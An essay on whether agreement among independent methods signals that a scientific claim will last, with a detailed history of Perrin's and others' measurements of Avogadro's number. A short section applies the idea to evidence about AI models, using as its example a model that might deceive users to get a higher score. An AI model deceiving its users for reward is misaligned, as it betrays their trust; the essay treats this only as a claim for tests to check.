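# Agreement among independent methods as a sign that a theory will last

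## What it means for methods to agree and for a theory to be stable

Scientists usually trust a result more when several unrelated methods produce it. Philosophers of science call this way of reasoning robustness, triangulation or consilience, among other names. Their standard example is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. Physicists in the early twentieth century calculated it from very different phenomena and got closely similar results. Such agreement is clearly some reason to believe a result, but it is harder to say whether it is also a sign that scientists will still accept the result after they have replaced their current theories.

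Success alone has proved a poor guide to whether a theory will last. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies were thought to give off. Physicists explained heat by a fluid called caloric, and light by waves in the ether, an invisible medium filling space. These theories accounted for much of the evidence, yet scientists have dropped all of them. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least partly true. Their usual reply, described in *The Prospective Stance in Realism* (Votsis, 2011), is that the parts of a theory that produced its success survive in its successors. But if a philosopher can identify those parts only by looking at what survived, the reply is empty, because whatever survived will be credited with the success. The philosopher Kyle Stanford therefore demands criteria that are "prospectively applicable", meaning that scientists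 could have applied them to past theories in their own day and can apply them to present theories before knowing whether those will last.

Votsis's own candidate is a theory's equations, with only as much interpretation as their confirmed predictions require. Agreement among independent methods is another candidate, and anyone can at least check today whether two methods agree. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, suggested that the laws scientists can derive in the most independent ways are the best protected from change, and so the most likely to carry over from one theory to the next. He based this on how the parts of a theory fit together, and did not test it against a historical record.

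### Stable, true and accepted claims

A claim is stable if later research keeps it, perhaps in refined form, when scientists replace the theories around it. For example, Newton used a force to explain why the planets travel round the Sun in nearly elliptical paths. Einstein later explained the paths without that force, but scientists kept the claim about their shape, with small corrections. The definition applies to claims rather than whole theories because scientists can replace a theory and still keep much of what it contained.

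A claim is stable if researchers keep using it, which they may do whether or not it is true. A false claim can stay in use for centuries if nobody has an instrument precise enough to expose the error, or if nobody looks for it. Votsis reports an argument by the philosopher Hasok Chang that survival through a change of theory is far from enough to show that the surviving part is true. True claims can also fall out of use. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the Earth circles the Sun, and most astronomers rejected the idea until well after Copernicus revived it. Still, truth is the most obvious explanation for why a claim would keep passing tests based on quite different theories, so anyone who wants truth has a reason to look for signs of stability. People who doubt that science reaches the truth can also ask whether a claim is stable.

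Consensus, by contrast, depends on how many experts accept a claim at a given time. In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) proposes it as the sign that a claim will last. He counts a claim as future-proof if at least 95% of the scientists in the field would call it a scientific fact, provided that the field is large and its members come from many countries and backgrounds. He holds that scientists have never overturned a claim that met this standard. By "future-proof" he means true as well as lasting. The review *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2024) quotes his definition, on which science has in such cases "hit upon the truth". His test deliberately considers only expert opinion about the evidence, whereas agreement among methods is part of the evidence. Experts often reach a consensus because methods agreed, but a claim that lasts may go without one for years.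 Many twentieth-century scientists fiercely opposed the idea that continents drift, as Vickers recalls in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*.

### Kinds of agreement

Repeating one method gives the least informative kind of agreement. If someone weighs a suitcase three times on the same bathroom scale and gets 21 kilograms each time, they have learned that the scale is consistent. But if the scale reads two kilograms too high, all three readings are wrong by the same amount.

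Multiple determination means establishing the same result by two or more different procedures, as police do when they rely on independent witnesses. A woman at a bus stop tells them that a red van left a yard at noon, and a man in an office across the road, who has never met her, says the same. Either could be mistaken, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Wimsatt calls a thing robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. On his account, investigators test for robustness by varying the procedures, looking for what stays the same, working out the conditions under which it does, and explaining the failures. For example, a third witness might have missed the van because of where she was standing.

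William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher and historian of science, introduced the term "consilience". As Coko (2023) explains in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, a hypothesis achieves consilience when it accounts, without adjustment, for facts of a different kind from those it was meant to explain. Suppose a householder finds her kitchen floor damp and guesses that a buried pipe has cracked. Later she notices that her water bill has doubled and that one strip of lawn stays green through a drought, and the cracked pipe explains both. Unlike the van example, where two routes led to one result, this is a case of one hypothesis explaining three different kinds of fact. Whewell's favourite example was Newton's law of gravitation, which explained both Kepler's laws of planetary motion and a slow drift in the direction of the Earth's axis.

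Idealised models, which include deliberately false simplifications to make them workable, can also agree. Suppose three friends want to know whether the train or the car is quicker. One ignores traffic in her estimate, another assumes a constant speed, and the third leaves out stops for fuel. All three conclude that the train is quicker, so the conclusion does not depend on any one of the simplifications. The biologist Richard Levins called such a conclusion a robust theorem, and *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) quotes his much-repeated summary: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". But none of the friends has timed a journey, and they may all be wrong if they all forgot the walk to the station.

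Economists rely heavily on agreement among models. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) separate a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the causes that interest the economist, from its tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics solvable. They argue that if a result stays the same when the tractability assumptions change, it is less likely to be a by-product of those assumptions. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether the substantial assumptions are true. Houkes and colleagues illustrate this limit with Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, in which two groups end up in separate neighbourhoods even when each person wants only a third of the neighbours to be from the same group. If a modeller lets the people look further and further across the board and gets the same outcome at every distance,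 the agreement bears on real cities only if she has reason to think that one of her models is correct.

Castellani (2024), in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, classifies arguments from agreement by where they start and what they are meant to support. She finds three robustness strategies in the literature: agreement across models, support for a theory from varied evidence, and the derivation of one result by many routes. (A doctor uses varied evidence when she checks a diagnosis of measles against the rash, the fever and a blood test.) She distinguishes consilience from all three because it involves surprise. A physicist who measures a quantity in a fourth way is looking for agreement, whereas nobody had seen a connection among the facts that Newton's law brought together. She adds that a few lines of evidence are enough for consilience if their agreement is unexpected. Surprise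 depends on what people already know, but it goes with the fact that nobody shaped the hypothesis to fit the new facts.

Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, divides the ground differently:

- Measurement robustness is agreement among different measurements of one quantity.
- Derivational robustness is agreement among models that start from different assumptions.
- Inferential robustness belongs to a conclusion that stays put when an analyst changes the assumptions with which she reads her data.
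- Causal robustness belongs to a relationship that holds as circumstances change, as when a switch lights a lamp in all weathers, and it helps to tell causes from mere correlations.

Woodward separates them to warn that a reason for valuing one kind may not apply to another. Kuorikoski and colleagues report that he denies that agreement among models makes their shared conclusion more credible. One can accept the warning without accepting that stronger claim. For example, the reasons for trusting three separate measurements of a number do not apply to three models that share most of their equations.

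### Auxiliary assumptions and independence

Drawing a result from an observation always requires assumptions about instruments or background theory, which philosophers call auxiliary assumptions. To get a temperature from the height of mercury in a glass tube, for example, one has to assume that mercury expands evenly and that the tube is equally wide all the way up. The woman at the bus stop likewise assumes that the clock she looked at was right. Methods often go wrong because an auxiliary assumption is false, and people combine methods in the hope that they will not all go wrong together. This is why the methods need to be independent, a word that covers at least three different conditions.

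**Independence of assumptions** holds when the methods do not rely on the same auxiliary assumptions. Two witnesses who took the time from the same slow church clock lack it. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017), Stegenga and Menon call a slightly broader condition "ontic independence" and doubt that any two real methods have entirely separate theoretical backgrounds. They argue that the overlap is harmless where the shared theory is well established. For example, it does no harm that two microscopes both depend on the wave theory of light. A shared assumption that might be false is a problem because it, rather than the truth of the hypothesis, may be producing the agreement. Apparent robustness that rests on an unnoticed dependence of this kind is called pseudo-robustness.

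**Independence of origin** holds when investigators obtain their results without knowing one another's, so that nobody adjusts one result to fit another. If the man in the office read the woman's statement in a newspaper before he spoke to the police, his own report adds little, even if he had a good view of the yard. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, describes an extreme case in which the second procedure is just someone recalling what the first one found, which adds nothing. Dependence is harder to spot in milder cases, such as when an experimenter who knows what value to expect may hunt for errors until he reaches it and then stop. Coko describes Whewell's example of independence, in which two cryptographers work on different messages and separately arrive at the same key.

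**Probabilistic independence** holds when, given whether the claim is true, one method's result does not change the chance of another's. Write H for the claim and E₁ and E₂ for the two results. Then

P(E₂ | E₁ and H) = P(E₂ | H),

and the same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. The words "given whether the claim is true" are essential. The reports of two good witnesses are bound to go together, because both witnesses are responding to the same van, and a detective who has heard the first report should expect the second. The condition rules out any further link between the reports once the facts about the van are fixed. Kuorikoski and colleagues put it in terms of error: the chance that one method fails must not depend on whether the other fails.

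Methods can meet one of these conditions and miss another. Stegenga and Menon show that lines of evidence resting on different materials and theories can support a hypothesis less strongly together than they do singly, so different foundations do not guarantee probabilistic independence. Hudson objects to the probabilistic condition itself. He argues that an experiment and a trivial variation on it count as independent once we take the truth of a claim as given, so a scientist could pile up support by repeating the same experiment. But in the suitcase example, if the scale may be reading heavy, a first reading of 21 kilograms makes a second reading of 21 more likely even for someone who knows that the true weight is 19. Repeated runs therefore fail the condition whenever they might share a fault, and Hudson himself points to common causes of this sort when he diagnoses the problem.

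However, the equation doesn't help a scientist decide which change of method would remove the shared fault. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach argues more generally that definitions of this type miss the diversity that matters in practice. He sketches an alternative that relates diversity to eliminating rival explanations.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

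Eliminating rivals is difficult because evidence often fits more than one explanation, including some that nobody has thought of. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, children who play violent video games a lot may be more aggressive in the playground because of the games, or because bullying or neglect leads to both the gaming and the aggression. A researcher can list and test those possibilities. Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives concerns rival theories that would explain the evidence but that nobody has yet thought of. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* sets out Stanford's claim that the best theories in fundamental science very likely have such rivals, at least as plausible on present evidence. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* points out that general relativity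 could have explained all the data available to Newton, yet nobody conceived of it until the twentieth century.

Philosophers call the hypothesis that none of the theories proposed so far is true the catch-all hypothesis. It is a problem for any argument from agreement, because such an argument assumes that the agreement would be a strange coincidence if the claim were false. The claim might be false because a theory that nobody has formulated is true, and nobody can calculate how probable the agreement would be under such a theory. This matters more for some claims than for others. It is hard to imagine that there is an alternative nobody has thought of to the claim that a van left at noon, but much easier to suppose that there are several to a theory of what gravity is.

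### Evidence about AI models

The question of whether a claim will last also arises for AI models. Their behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, so developers cannot simply read the code to learn what a model will do. An alignment claim is about what a model is disposed to do, or why, and bears on whether the model acts as intended. An example is the claim that a certain model will not deceive its users even when deception would get it a higher score.

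In a behavioural test, researchers put the model in chosen situations and judge it by what it outputs or does. Interpretability is the study of the model's internal computations. Researchers record the numbers that pass through the network as it runs and try to work out what they represent, sometimes by changing them and observing the effect. Theorists start from assumptions about training, or about goal-directed systems in general, and derive which dispositions to expect without observing a particular model.

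If a behavioural test and an interpretability method both supported the same alignment claim, their agreement would be multiple determination, provided that both concerned the same disposition. Agreement between either of them and theory would be closer to a successful prediction, or to consilience if the theorist had devised the theory to explain other facts. The conditions on independence that apply to witnesses also apply here. If a researcher picks out an internal pattern because it matched the model's behaviour in a test, the interpretability result already depends on the test result, and the two lose some independence of origin.

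## How Perrin and his contemporaries measured Avogadro's number

Avogadro's number, written N, is the number of molecules in one gram-molecule of a substance. A gram-molecule is the amount that, as a gas, fills the same volume as two grams of hydrogen at the same temperature and pressure. For oxygen this is 32 grams, so one oxygen molecule weighs 32/N grams. Nineteenth-century chemists could work out that an oxygen molecule is 16 times as heavy as a hydrogen molecule, but they needed N to get its weight in grams. Since 2019 the international system of units has fixed N at exactly 6.02214076 × 10²³. Around 1900 physicists had only rough estimates, and some of their colleagues doubted that molecules existed.

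### Why scientists still disputed atoms

Chemists used atoms to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions, and physicists used the kinetic theory to explain heat and gas pressure by the motion of molecules. Critics such as the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Ernst Mach objected that nobody had observed a molecule, and that science could state its laws in terms of energy and other measurable quantities. Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, describes the dispute as partly about whether physics needed unobservable things at all, and what could ever confirm them. Another objection was that the kinetic theory made the second law of thermodynamics only overwhelmingly probable, while many physicists took it to be exact.

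Rough agreement among methods already existed but had not settled the matter. Merz (1906) recalls an 1883 lecture in which Lord Kelvin estimated the size of molecules from the wave theory of light, the electricity of metals in contact, capillary attraction and the kinetic theory. The four estimates agreed only to within a factor of ten in diameter, or a factor of a thousand in volume.

The best estimate of N came from the kinetic theory. The friction between layers of a gas depends on how far molecules travel between collisions, and therefore on the total area they present to one another. How a strongly compressed gas departs from the simple gas laws depends on the total volume of its molecules. From the area and the volume, a physicist can calculate the diameter of a molecule and N. The calculation treats molecules as spheres, and the French physicist Jean Perrin thought that an error of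 30% would be no surprise. In *Atoms* (1916), the English version of his book *Les Atomes* (1913), he wrote that the kinetic theory "fails to carry complete conviction, because of the many hypotheses it involves."

Physicists had built the kinetic theory to explain the behaviour of gases, so its success with gases proved little. Coko reports that by 1901 Perrin had argued that the theory's numbers could be compared with numbers drawn from quite different phenomena, and that close agreement would be the best evidence for molecules short of seeing one.

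Perrin studied Brownian movement, the constant, irregular motion of microscopic particles in a liquid. The botanist Robert Brown began to study it in 1827, in particles from pollen. He then found it in particles of window glass, minerals and even a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out life as the cause. Coko's *Controlling the Invisible* describes how investigators spent decades eliminating other possible causes, such as evaporation and vibration from the street. By the end of the century, molecular motion was the most probable explanation, but nobody had tested it quantitatively.

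### Perrin's height-distribution experiment

Chemists knew from the pressure of solutions that a dissolved molecule, however heavy, has the same average energy of motion as a gas molecule at the same temperature. Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, based his test on the bold assumption that this holds for particles of any size, even a grain of resin large enough to see under a microscope. He could not check this from the grains' speed, because a grain changes direction too often for anyone to follow its real path. Earlier observers who tried got energies about 100,000 times too small.

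He looked instead at how the grains spread out by height. Air gets thinner with altitude because gravity pulls the molecules down while their motion scatters them, and its density halves about every 6 kilometres. If grains in water behave like the molecules of a very heavy gas, they should thin out in the same way over a much shorter distance. Take a thin horizontal slice of the liquid after it has settled. There are more grains below the slice than above it, so they press on it harder from below, and the difference in pressure just supports the weight of the grains inside. Adding up such slices from one level to another gives

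ln(n₀/n) = N m g h / (R T)

Here n₀ is the concentration of grains at the lower level and n the concentration at a level higher by h, and ln is the natural logarithm. The acceleration due to gravity is g, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per gram-molecule per degree) and T is the temperature above absolute zero. The remaining quantity, m, is the mass of a grain less the mass of the water it displaces:

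m = (4/3) π a³ (Δ − δ)

where a is the grain's radius, Δ its density and δ the density of water. Perrin could measure everything except N.

**Preparing equal grains.** Perrin used gamboge, a yellow resin sold as watercolour paint, which forms tiny spheres of many sizes in water. He spun the mixture in a centrifuge at, for example, 30 turns a second for an hour, poured off the liquid above the sediment, and repeated this with fresh water until the liquid came out almost clear. By then the sediment held only grains big enough to sink the whole length of the tube in that time. He then spun these grains in water for slightly less time, and those still in the liquid were all nearly the same size.

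To find the particles' mass, Perrin needed their density. He put pieces of dried resin in water and added potassium bromide until they neither rose nor sank, which gave a density 1.205 times that of water for one batch. A second method, weighing a flask filled with the mixture, gave 1.207.

The radius was harder to measure. Perrin timed how fast a cloud of grains sank in a narrow tube and applied Stokes's law, which gives the friction on a sphere moving through a liquid. The chemist Jacques Duclaux objected that nobody had shown that the law held for spheres in Brownian motion, so Perrin found the radius in two other ways. He added a little acid, which made the grains stick to the glass, and counted how many there were in a known mass of resin. He also measured the length of the short rows that some grains formed. For one batch the three methods gave 0.46, 0.45 and 0.455 thousandths of a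 millimetre. For his best batch he used only the first two, which gave 0.213 and 0.212. Perrin took the agreement as proof that Stokes's law holds at this scale, so he was already relying on multiple determination within a single experiment.

**Counting at several heights.** Perrin sealed a drop of the liquid in a cell a tenth of a millimetre deep and viewed it through a microscope that kept only a very thin layer in focus. He couldn't count hundreds of moving grains at once, so he blocked the view except for a needle hole, through which he saw at most five or six. About every 15 seconds, he glanced in and noted the number. He made thousands of these readings, alternating between levels. The distribution settled within about three hours and was the same after 15 days. Microbes sometimes got in and stirred up the grains, but the same distribution returned once they had starved.

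In his most careful series, Perrin counted 13,000 grains at four levels, each 0.03 millimetres above the last. The concentrations were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. An exact exponential law would give about 100, 48, 23 and 11.1.

These counts are enough to work out N. The radius was 0.212 thousandths of a millimetre, or 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ metres, so each grain had a volume of 3.99 × 10⁻²⁰ cubic metres. The resin was denser than water by 206.7 kilograms per cubic metre, which makes m equal to 8.25 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. The top level was 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ metres above the bottom one, so m g h is 7.28 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 20 °C, R T is 2,436 joules, and the logarithm of 100/12 is 2.12. Then

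N = 2.12 × 2,436 / (7.28 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7.1 × 10²³

Perrin's value was 7.05 × 10²³, 17% above the modern one. The calculation uses the cube of the grains' radius, so a radius 5% too small would explain the whole error, although Perrin's two measurements of it agreed to within half a per cent.

Perrin repeated the experiment with other grains, including grains of mastic, a resin used in varnish. The heaviest grains weighed about 40 times as much as the lightest. The first, crude series put N somewhere between 5 and 8 × 10²³, and the others gave values from 6.5 to 7.5 × 10²³. Perrin pointed out that the experiment could easily have gone against him. Beforehand, nobody could have ruled out that the grains would all settle on the bottom, which would have made N infinite, or spread evenly, which would have made it zero.

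### The values available by late 1908

Other physicists were estimating N in different ways at the same time. Several calculated it from the charge of the electron, e. Releasing one gram of hydrogen from a solution takes about 96,500 coulombs of electricity, and each of the N hydrogen atoms in that gram carries one unit of charge, so N is 96,500 divided by e. At the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, physicists estimated e by letting water droplets condense on charged particles in a gas and timing how fast the cloud fell. In Manchester, Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger worked with alpha particles, the charged helium atoms that radium emits. They counted the particles, measured their total charge and divided that by the count. Max Planck and Hendrik Lorentz each got N from black-body radiation, the light and heat given off by an ideal hot body.

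Coko lists the values that existed when Perrin finished his height experiments.

| Phenomenon | Main auxiliary assumption | N (× 10²³) | Difference from today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | Molecules act as hard spheres | about 7 | +16% |
| Electron charge, from droplets | Each droplet forms on a single charged particle | 4.3 to 9.6 | −29% to +59% |
| Black-body radiation (Planck) | Energy comes in fixed units | 6.1 | +1% |
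| Black-body radiation (Lorentz) | Electrons in a metal have the same average energy as gas molecules | 7.7 | +28% |
| Radioactivity (Rutherford) | Each alpha particle carries two units of charge | 6.2 to 7.7 | +3% to +28% |
| Height of grains (Perrin) | Grains have the same average energy as molecules | 7.05 | +17% |

The agreement was still loose, and a range as wide as 4.3 to 9.6 could hardly have contradicted Perrin. But the methods had very little in common, and any of them could have been wrong by a factor of a hundred.

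### Einstein's formula and the results that contradicted it

Albert Einstein had proposed another test in 1905. Einstein, in *Investigations on the Theory of the Brownian Movement*, calculated that if the kinetic theory is right, particles big enough to see under a microscope must move by distances that are easy to observe. He avoided the problem of speed by considering only the straight-line distance between where a grain starts and where it ends up:

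ξ² = (R T / N) × τ / (3 π η a)

Here ξ² is the average squared displacement along one horizontal direction during a time τ, and η is the viscosity of the liquid. The formula relies on Stokes's law and on the same assumption about average energy as Perrin's experiment.

The first three attempts to confirm the formula failed. In Sweden, The Svedberg measured displacements four to six times too large but still announced a rough confirmation. Perrin showed that this could not be right, because the formula would hold only if Svedberg's grains were so small that he had missed all but one in 12,000 when he counted them. Svedberg had also described the grains as moving in regular waves, which Perrin attributed to an illusion. In Germany, Max Seddig accepted that his test had failed and blamed his method.

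Victor Henri's result, from Paris in 1908, was the most damaging. He filmed grains of rubber latex and found that they moved nearly three times as far as Einstein's formula predicted. When he added a trace of acid, they moved only about a ninth as far as before. This should have been impossible under Einstein's theory, since the acid hardly changes the liquid's viscosity. Henri's results fit the view, still held by some French physicists, that electrical forces helped to cause the movement.

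Perrin recalls that the physicists around him decided without hesitation that Einstein's theory was incomplete or wrong. They kept the molecular explanation of Brownian movement because the height experiment supported it. Like Perrin, they supposed that Einstein had made a bad assumption.

But Henri had only estimated the size of his grains, while Perrin knew the size of his. Perrin's student Chaudesaigues followed one grain at a time, marking its position every half minute. In one series the grains moved 8.4 thousandths of a millimetre on average in 30 seconds and 17.5 in two minutes, about twice as far in four times as long, as the formula requires. The separate series gave quite scattered values of N, such as 9.4 × 10²³ for some larger grains and 5.6 × 10²³ for grains in thick sugar solution. After adding measurements on mastic, Perrin had about 3,000 displacements, which gave 7.15 × 10²³.

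This figure was almost the same as his 7.05, and Perrin said that the agreement left no room for doubt. It was good evidence for Einstein's formula but less impressive as a measurement of N, because both figures were more than 15% too high. They came partly from the same grains, and both depended on the same measurements of radius.

Perrin showed that the formula works, and that acid has no noticeable effect on grains far from the glass. Coko writes that Perrin conclusively resolved the conflict with Henri, but Perrin never found out what had gone wrong in Henri's experiment. He attributed it to "some unknown complication" or a systematic error. Since acid makes grains stick to glass, some of Henri's grains may have been too close to the walls.

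Einstein had also worked out how much a grain should turn. If α² is the average squared angle of rotation about one axis, then

α² = (R T / N) × τ / (4 π η a³)

A grain a thousandth of a millimetre across should turn by about 100 degrees a second, too fast to measure. Perrin therefore made mastic spheres about 13 times as wide and floated them in a urea solution of the same density. Some had small flaws inside, which he could use as markers. From about 200 measurements he found a typical rotation of 14.5 degrees a minute, which gave N as 6.5 × 10²³. The formula had predicted 14 degrees. These spheres were about 100,000 times as heavy as his smallest gamboge grains, so his results now supported the assumption about average energy over a very wide range of masses.

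### The thirteen determinations of 1913

By the time of *Les Atomes* Perrin could list thirteen values. The table below gives the figures from *Atoms*.

| Phenomenon | Main auxiliary assumption | N (× 10²³) | Difference from today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | Molecules act as hard spheres | 6.2 | +3% |
| Height of grains | Grains have the same average energy as molecules | 6.83 | +13% |
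| Displacement of grains | The same, and Stokes's law | 6.88 | +14% |
| Rotation of grains | Energy of rotation equals energy of forward motion | 6.5 | +8% |
| Diffusion of grains | Einstein's formula for diffusion, which uses Stokes's law | 6.9 | +15% |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | Chance variations in density scatter the light | 7.5 | +25% |
| Blue of the sky | Air molecules, and not dust, scatter the light | 6.0 (?) | 0% |
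| Black-body radiation | Energy comes in fixed units | 6.4 | +6% |
| Charged spheres in a gas | Friction on a tiny sphere in air follows a known law | 6.8 | +13% |
| Charge of alpha particles | Each carries two units of charge | 6.25 | +4% |
| Helium from radioactive elements | Each alpha particle becomes one helium atom | 6.4 | +6% |
| Radium lost | Each radium atom that breaks up emits one alpha particle | 7.1 | +18% |
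| Energy radiated by radium | Nearly all the heat comes from alpha particles | 6.0 | 0% |

Perrin himself put the question mark beside the sky value. In 1909 the same method had given only a range from 3 to 15. The charged-sphere experiments include Robert Millikan's, and physicists later had to correct his value for the electron's charge.

All thirteen values are within 25% of the modern one, which is remarkable for phenomena as different as the colour of the sky and the decay of radium. But eleven of them are too high and none is clearly too low. The average of all thirteen is about 6.6 × 10²³, or 10% above the modern value. If the errors had been unrelated, they would probably have cancelled out more fully.

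The thirteen values were also not fully independent. All four values from radioactivity used a count of the alpha particles from a radioactive source, and all four values from grains assumed that grains and molecules have the same average energy. Rutherford and Geiger had at least checked their count by two methods. They counted the jerks that particles produced in an electrical instrument and the flashes they produced on a screen, and the totals agreed to within 1 or 2%.

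Some of the closest matches were partly luck. In 1909 Perrin was struck that the decay of radium gave 7.06 × 10²³, almost exactly his own result. The calculation assumed that radium has a half-life of 2,000 years. The modern figure is about 1,600 years, which would have given 5.6 × 10²³ with the particle count he used. The value from helium also matched his in 1909, at 7.1 × 10²³, but by 1913 better measurements had lowered it to 6.4 × 10²³.

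Perrin stressed that the results could not have influenced one another. As an example, he said that a physicist named Moulin had calculated the helium value only after Perrin had published. This shows that Moulin's figure didn't influence Perrin's, but Perrin's could still have influenced Moulin's, although Moulin was using other people's measurements.

Perrin's 1913 table omits a method he had used in 1909, which estimated N from the speed at which ions, or charged atoms, move through water. Silver gave between 6.3 and 10.8 × 10²³, but potassium gave 3 × 10²³ and caesium 2.5 × 10²³. His 1909 summary table lists "6 to 15" for this method, a range that leaves out the two low values. He had a reasonable excuse, because he suspected either that Stokes's law fails for objects so small or that a potassium ion is much smaller than an atom in the solid metal. Chemists now know that the ion is indeed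 much smaller. But anyone who saw only the 1913 table would have thought that every method agreed.

### How the sceptics responded

Ostwald, the most famous convert, changed his mind before most of this evidence existed. In a preface to a new edition of his chemistry textbook, dated November 1908, he announced that experiments had now shown matter to be made of separate particles. This was about five years before Perrin published his table of thirteen results. Ostwald cited only two findings, the isolation and counting of ions in gases and the agreement of Brownian movement with the kinetic theory, and he gave Perrin particular credit for the second.

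The mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had long treated atoms as only a convenient hypothesis, declared in 1912 that they were real. The number of different methods that agreed impressed him most. After *Les Atomes*, almost all physicists and chemists accepted atoms. Mach never did so in print before his death in 1916, and the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, who died the same year, also remained opposed.

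Perrin left the remaining doubters a way to accept his results, which still matters to philosophers who disagree about what he proved. *Atoms* points out that N appears in all thirteen equations, so anyone can eliminate it to leave twelve equations that contain only observable quantities. For example, a physicist who measures the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron can predict how fast tiny spheres will spread through water without mentioning molecules.

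## What the agreement on Avogadro's number established

Anyone who accepts Perrin's measurements must at least accept the twelve equations that remain once N is eliminated, and it can hardly be chance that they hold. Philosophers disagree about how to infer from this that molecules exist. Coko lists nine readings of Perrin's argument. They differ on which of his claims the agreement supported, and therefore on which claims a physicist in 1913 had reason to expect to last.

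### From agreement to a cause

Wesley Salmon explained the agreement by a common cause. If two students hand in the same essay and neither copied from the other, a teacher will conclude that both used the same source. Similarly, if molecules exist, every experiment depends on the same number of them. Salmon reasoned that without molecules the experiments would be unrelated and their agreement would be "an utterly astonishing coincidence" (quoted in Mayo, 1996, *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*).

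However, *Cartwright, Causality, and Coincidence* (Mayo, 1986) points out that evidence that the experiments have something in common is not yet evidence that the common thing is molecules. Similarly, the teacher knows that there is a source but not which one.

Nancy Cartwright's version is more cautious. She believes in the unobservable things that cause what we observe, but not in the truth of theoretical laws, because rival laws often explain the same facts equally well. If too much water explains the yellow leaves on her lemon tree, then the water must be there, and she can test that by experiment. She thinks Perrin likewise inferred the most probable cause. Any one of his calculations would have been enough if he had been sure how molecules produced the effect, but he was not, and each result might have been an artefact of his apparatus or his model. It would be very odd, though, for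 so many artefacts to give the same number.

Mayo replies with an example about photographs. If a halo appears around someone's head in pictures from several cameras and laboratories, this rules out a hole in the film box, but the light may still come from a mirror or a stained-glass window. Similarly, agreement on N shows that the effect is real but does not identify its cause. To conclude that molecules are the cause, Cartwright has to exclude the rival explanations, which she says believers in theoretical laws cannot do. Mayo's point seems right about agreement alone, though Perrin also had other evidence.

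### Testing whether the grains moved at random

Mayo herself relies mostly on that other evidence. She holds that a result supports a hypothesis only if the result is very probable when the hypothesis is true and very improbable when it is false. Agreement on N meets the first condition. To meet the second, Perrin had to show that the grains moved completely irregularly. If a current or a vibration were pushing them, neighbouring grains would move in roughly the same direction. Irregular movement therefore counts against every such cause, including any that nobody had listed.

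In one test Perrin took 500 displacements of gamboge grains, each over 30 seconds, and redrew them on paper from a single starting point. He divided the area around that point into nine rings and calculated how many end points chance would put in each. He expected 32 in the innermost ring, 107 in the third and 7 in the outermost, and he found 34, 106 and 9. Across all nine rings, truly random movement would fit his predictions worse than his data did more than nine times in ten.

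Mayo argues that a value of N near the expected one could count in favour of molecules only after such tests. She notes that several experiments gave good values even though Perrin and others showed that the experiments' assumptions did not hold. The tests also supported the conclusion, without needing a value of N, that a liquid obeys the second law of thermodynamics only as a matter of probability, because it keeps grains moving at random with no outside source of energy.

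But random movement of the grains does not show what is hitting them. Coko reports that by 1906 Perrin had inferred from Brownian movement that liquids contain small moving parts. He could not yet say whether these were the molecules of the kinetic theory, or even whether they were of similar size. To find out, he had to compare a number from the grains with a number from gases, so agreement between different phenomena was essential after all. Mayo also considers only the rival explanations available at the time. She defends this by saying that no empirical inference excludes every hypothesis anyone might think of, which is true but does not solve the problem of unconceived alternatives.

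### Putting the argument in terms of probability

Peter Achinstein tries to combine the two kinds of evidence. In his reconstruction, as Chen and Hricko describe it in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, Perrin first relied on the elimination of other causes of Brownian movement, which made molecules a likely explanation. He then showed that his results were very probable if molecules exist. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, objects that Achinstein concludes only that the probability of the atomic hypothesis went up, while his premises already put it at a half or more, which Mach would not have granted.

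Stathis Psillos asks for less at the start. Write p for the probability of the atomic hypothesis before the measurements. Let f be the probability of getting the observed value of N if the hypothesis is false, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is true. Afterwards the hypothesis has the probability

p / (p + f (1 − p))

If f is one hundredth, a prior probability p of 10% rises to about 92%, but a p of one in 10,000 rises to only 1%. Psillos therefore needs p to be "not very low", and he thinks the earlier work on Brownian movement ensured this.

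Chen and Hricko ask what the atomic hypothesis includes. If it is only the claim that matter is made of separate pieces, people had held it since antiquity with little success, and it explains too little to have a reasonably high prior probability, p. If it includes the details of nineteenth-century chemistry and the kinetic theory, Perrin's measurements did not test most of it. The probability of the agreement if the hypothesis is false, f, is also a problem. The rival for Perrin's opponents was continuous matter, which gives no reason to expect these phenomena to yield one number. But the hypothesis would also be false if some unspecified alternative were true, and nobody can work out f for this catch-all hypothesis.

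### Measuring N without believing in molecules

Van Fraassen thinks these philosophers misunderstand what Perrin was doing. He takes from the mathematician Hermann Weyl two requirements on any quantity in a theory. Scientists must be able to use the theory to work out the quantity's value from measurements, and different ways of working it out must give the same value. Van Fraassen calls this empirical grounding.

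One of his examples is the Atwood machine, in which two masses, M and m, hang from a string over a pulley. According to Newton's laws, their acceleration is proportional to (M − m)/(M + m). If they accelerate at a fifth of the rate of free fall, M is one and a half times m. But the experimenter observes only an acceleration, which counts as a measurement of mass only if Newton's laws are applied to the machine.

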